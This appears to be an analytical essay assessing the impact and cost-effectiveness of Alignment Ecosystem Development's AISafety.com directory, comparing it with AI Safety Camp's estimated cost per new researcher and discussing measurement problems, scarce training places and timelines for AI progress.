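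One reader commented under *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* that they had found AED's communities list through the map, and that it included many groups they hadn't known about. In the team's own interviews, regular users knew of only one or two of the site's pages. This also fits the theory, but it suggests that putting everything at one address doesn't solve the problem by itself.

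Some of what newcomers lack is harder to put in a directory. According to *Lateral workshop applications*, most of the misses among applicants to one workshop came from people who hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. The writer guessed that people learn these gradually from many sources, and offered a list of resources, which is a reasonable start, though applicants still have to do the reading.

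### Whether people use the site and act on it

Alignment Ecosystem Development tells donors that it has "a strong track record" of supporting field-building projects, but gives no numbers for use or results. It also doesn't seem to have published traffic figures for AISafety.com, which would be the simplest test of whether the site reaches people.

When the site relaunched in 2024, the team asked readers how likely they were to use it within a year, and how likely they were to send it to someone else. Readers answered in a comment thread, where people who like a project are more likely to reply, and they were reporting their intentions rather than actual use.

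The testimonials are positive but not very specific. One reader of the 2023 map announcement thought the field undervalued this kind of coordination work compared with training. Judd Rosenblatt, a donor, called AED's work neglected. Neither described taking a course or getting a grant because of AED. SFF's grant shows that some experienced evaluators thought AED was worth funding, but SFF doesn't seem to have published their reasons.

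It is also unclear how many visitors go on to take further steps into the field. The natural way to test the redesign announced in *New homepage for AI safety resources* would be to compare how many people did so before and after it. Courses, local groups and funders could help by asking applicants how they found them. No results of this kind have been published for AISafety.com.

An older survey does show which resources people found useful. The host of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, listed 24 resources and asked people to rate those they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Of the 99 people who rated at least some of the list, the average rating was highest for AI Safety Camp (3.4), followed by conversations with alignment researchers at conferences (3.1) and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (3.0). Alignment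 professionals were most likely to recommend the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to newcomers, followed by Rob Miles's videos.

The ranking changed when the host multiplied each average by the number of people who had used the resource. The 80,000 Hours podcast then came first with 167 points, one ahead of the book *Superintelligence*. AISC scored at most 85, so no more than 25 of the 99 could have rated it.

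None of AED's lists was among the 24 resources, and a software error spoiled the data of anyone who went back to change a rating. Still, the survey shows why a directory might help, since some of the most useful resources had reached relatively few people. A directory could help anyone who hadn't heard of the camp, but not anyone who had applied and found it full.

### A comparison with AI Safety Camp

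AED and AI Safety Camp both try to bring people into the field, so the camp's cost per researcher is a rough benchmark for AED's spending. In early 2024, the camp's organizers gave a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. To match that on about $100,000 a year, AISafety.com would have to produce about three to eight researchers annually who would not have entered the field without it.

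The final assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), kept this range but added a wider one around it, from an optimistic $6,000 to a pessimistic $60,000. The wider range would put AED's target between about two and 17 researchers.

Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting their camp project. Thirteen of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. The other eight, 7.9% of the 101, had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5–10%, then assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000.

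The true rate could be much lower. They also surveyed past participants, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total, and four of those said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate falls to 1.6%, and each new researcher costs between $37,500 and $187,500. AED could then match the camp with fewer than three additional researchers a year, perhaps with one every two years. A less effective camp sets an easier target for AED, so meeting that target would not prove that AED is a good use of money.

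The camp's organizers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp themselves, though Holton investigated independently. Counting researchers also doesn't measure how good they are. A critic of the camp pointed out that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so it would be better to estimate the value of the alumni's later work. Holton and Yagudin didn't try, because they thought the quality of safety research was too hard to judge.

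In the comments, Holton converted the estimate into quality-adjusted years of research, and first got 333 years per million dollars. Another commenter, Joel Becker, objected that Holton was borrowing from a model that discounted future research by 20% a year and gave engineers much less weight than scientists. Holton cut the figure to about 75, and added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that. At those rates, $100,000 would buy between four and eight years of research.

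Funders could also compare funding AED with supporting a researcher who is already in the field. Holton and Yagudin estimated that supporting one costs about $80,000 a year, so AISafety.com's budget would support one for 15 months. This is probably a fairer comparison for a small grant, since the money could easily have gone to such a researcher instead.

### Why a directory's effect is hard to measure

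A project's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Holton and Yagudin could start from a list of the camp's participants, but a website has no list of its users unless it asks them to register. Most people looking for AI safety courses are already interested in the subject, and many would have found a course anyway, perhaps a few days later. The assessment of the camp had this problem too, although attending a camp takes months rather than the seconds needed to click on a link.

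Credit for a new researcher also has to be shared among the programs that helped them. One commenter on the assessment, jacquesthibs, left a job, attended AISC, got involved with the research group EleutherAI through the camp's mentors, and took AGI Safety Fundamentals at the same time. Two rounds of MATS followed, then about a year of independent research on a grant. If someone like this first heard of the camp from a website, the website deserves some of the credit, but clearly not all of it. If AED claimed a tenth, it would have to help between 33 and 83 such people a year to match the three to eight researchers in the comparison.

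Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part. Kidd also thinks it is generally much cheaper to turn newcomers into people who understand the problem than to turn those people into researchers who can get funding or a job. On this view, AED should count the people it has informed and expect a low cost for each. Linda Linsefors, one of AISC's organizers, dislikes the pipeline model because people's careers are much less orderly.

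AED could still learn a lot with little effort. It could ask visitors for an email address and write to them a year later. It could also compare visits to an organization's site before and after listing it. Tarbell, for example, could check whether more people arrived from AISafety.com after Robertson added it to the map. The comparison would measure visits rather than careers, but it would be better than nothing.

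### Jobs, mentors and money

Perhaps people can find the opportunities, but the opportunities are full. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, from April 2025, draws on conversations with dozens of professionals who took an introductory course, decided to change careers, and then met one early rejection after another. The writer thinks they often lacked "context", meaning familiarity with the field's organizations, ideas, people and culture. The writer also guesses that 30–50% of paid roles never go through an open hiring round, and a job board can't list roles that nobody advertises.

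This is partly an argument for AED. The writer's list of what applicants need starts with understanding what the various organizations do, and the post links to the announcement of the 2023 map. But the list also includes going to conferences and volunteering, and a directory can only help people find these.

Training places are scarce as well. A rejection letter in *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, from a program in Lisbon, tells applicants that there were many more strong candidates than places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* uses the term "Near Misses" for people who would have been a good fit had there been room. Kidd believes that training and mentorship limit the supply of researchers more than money does, and wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants. When a program is full, sending it another good applicant gives it one more application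 to read and mostly means that someone else misses out, so the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute.

AED's best reply is that it does more than send people to courses and jobs. The Lisbon letter directs rejected applicants to things they can start on their own, and a directory is useful for finding them. The site also lists funders, and the team added its toolkit for founders because it thought a lack of organizations was partly holding the field back. *There should be more AI safety orgs* similarly argues that many people at technology companies would join a safety organization but wouldn't risk doing independent research. Linsefors adds that AISC finds project leads through open applications, so it can grow without relying on a few famous mentors.

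So the objection applies mostly to the jobs and training pages, and less to the pages for funders and founders. But the newest appeals don't suggest that the field mainly needs more information. In November 2026, andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues offered to organize events for safety groups because the community was short of people to handle operations (*We want to run AI safety events for you!*). Gates called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential, and thought there was little time left to slow AI down (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026). Gates's assessment isn't neutral, since Gates founded a grassroots group and the organizations in the roundup mostly wrote their own descriptions.

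In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already worry that AI is moving too fast, but the problem is that the issue isn't yet a high enough priority for them. Most of them also can't change careers. AISafety.com lists advocacy groups and can send them donors and volunteers, but it mainly serves people who have already decided to look for something to do.

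### Search engines, chatbots and other lists

Someone who wants an AI safety course can also ask a search engine or a chatbot. AED has considered adding its own chatbot to direct visitors according to their goals, skills and location. There are also other lists, such as cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which covers programs that are open to outsiders, currently running, and either funded or free. Its existence suggests that people need such lists, but it also means that some of AISafety.com's visitors would have found what they needed without the site.

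The reply is that somebody has to keep the information current. Application windows are short, and cleverhack warned that by October 2026 many of the coming winter's programs had already closed applications. A chatbot that relies on an old page could easily send someone to a closed program. If it relies on AISafety.com instead, AED has helped someone who may never visit the site and so wouldn't be counted in its traffic figures. AED could test this argument by asking several chatbots each month for open courses and funders and counting the mistakes.

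### Research that speeds up AI or comes too late

Having more people in AI safety is good only if their work helps. Holton and Yagudin had to assume that it does, and acknowledged that the assumption would be wrong if the research is ineffective or increases the risk.

plex has doubts about both. In a LessWrong comment, plex expected most current alignment efforts to "fall apart with future systems". Seth Herd replied that present methods would still be useful for aligning those systems, but that there was a gap they probably didn't cover. plex has also guessed that Anthropic's existence brings advanced AI up to eight months closer. More than half of that effect, in plex's estimate, comes from people who would otherwise have been unwilling to work for a company building such systems, or would have worked less enthusiastically. plex thought Anthropic improved the chances of a good outcome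 too, by a lot if alignment turns out not to need deep philosophical work, which plex considers unlikely, and by somewhat less if it does.

By this reasoning, a directory that leads someone to a safety job at an AI company could do both good and harm. AED's online course on agent foundations, which is meant to prepare people for work on alignment that would hold up against superintelligence, fits plex's views much better. But the map and the other lists cover the whole field, including research that plex expects to fail. AED could give more prominence to the work it thinks most useful, but then it would be ranking projects, which it has chosen not to do, and its judgments might be wrong.

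Another problem is that newcomers may take too long to start contributing. plex expected AI systems to be able to do month-long tasks by around mid-2027, and doubted that people would keep meaningful control for long after that. Someone who started an introductory course in December 2026 and took three years to become a researcher would be ready in late 2029. If plex is even roughly right, AED would do more good by helping experienced professionals, donors and volunteers who can be useful within months.
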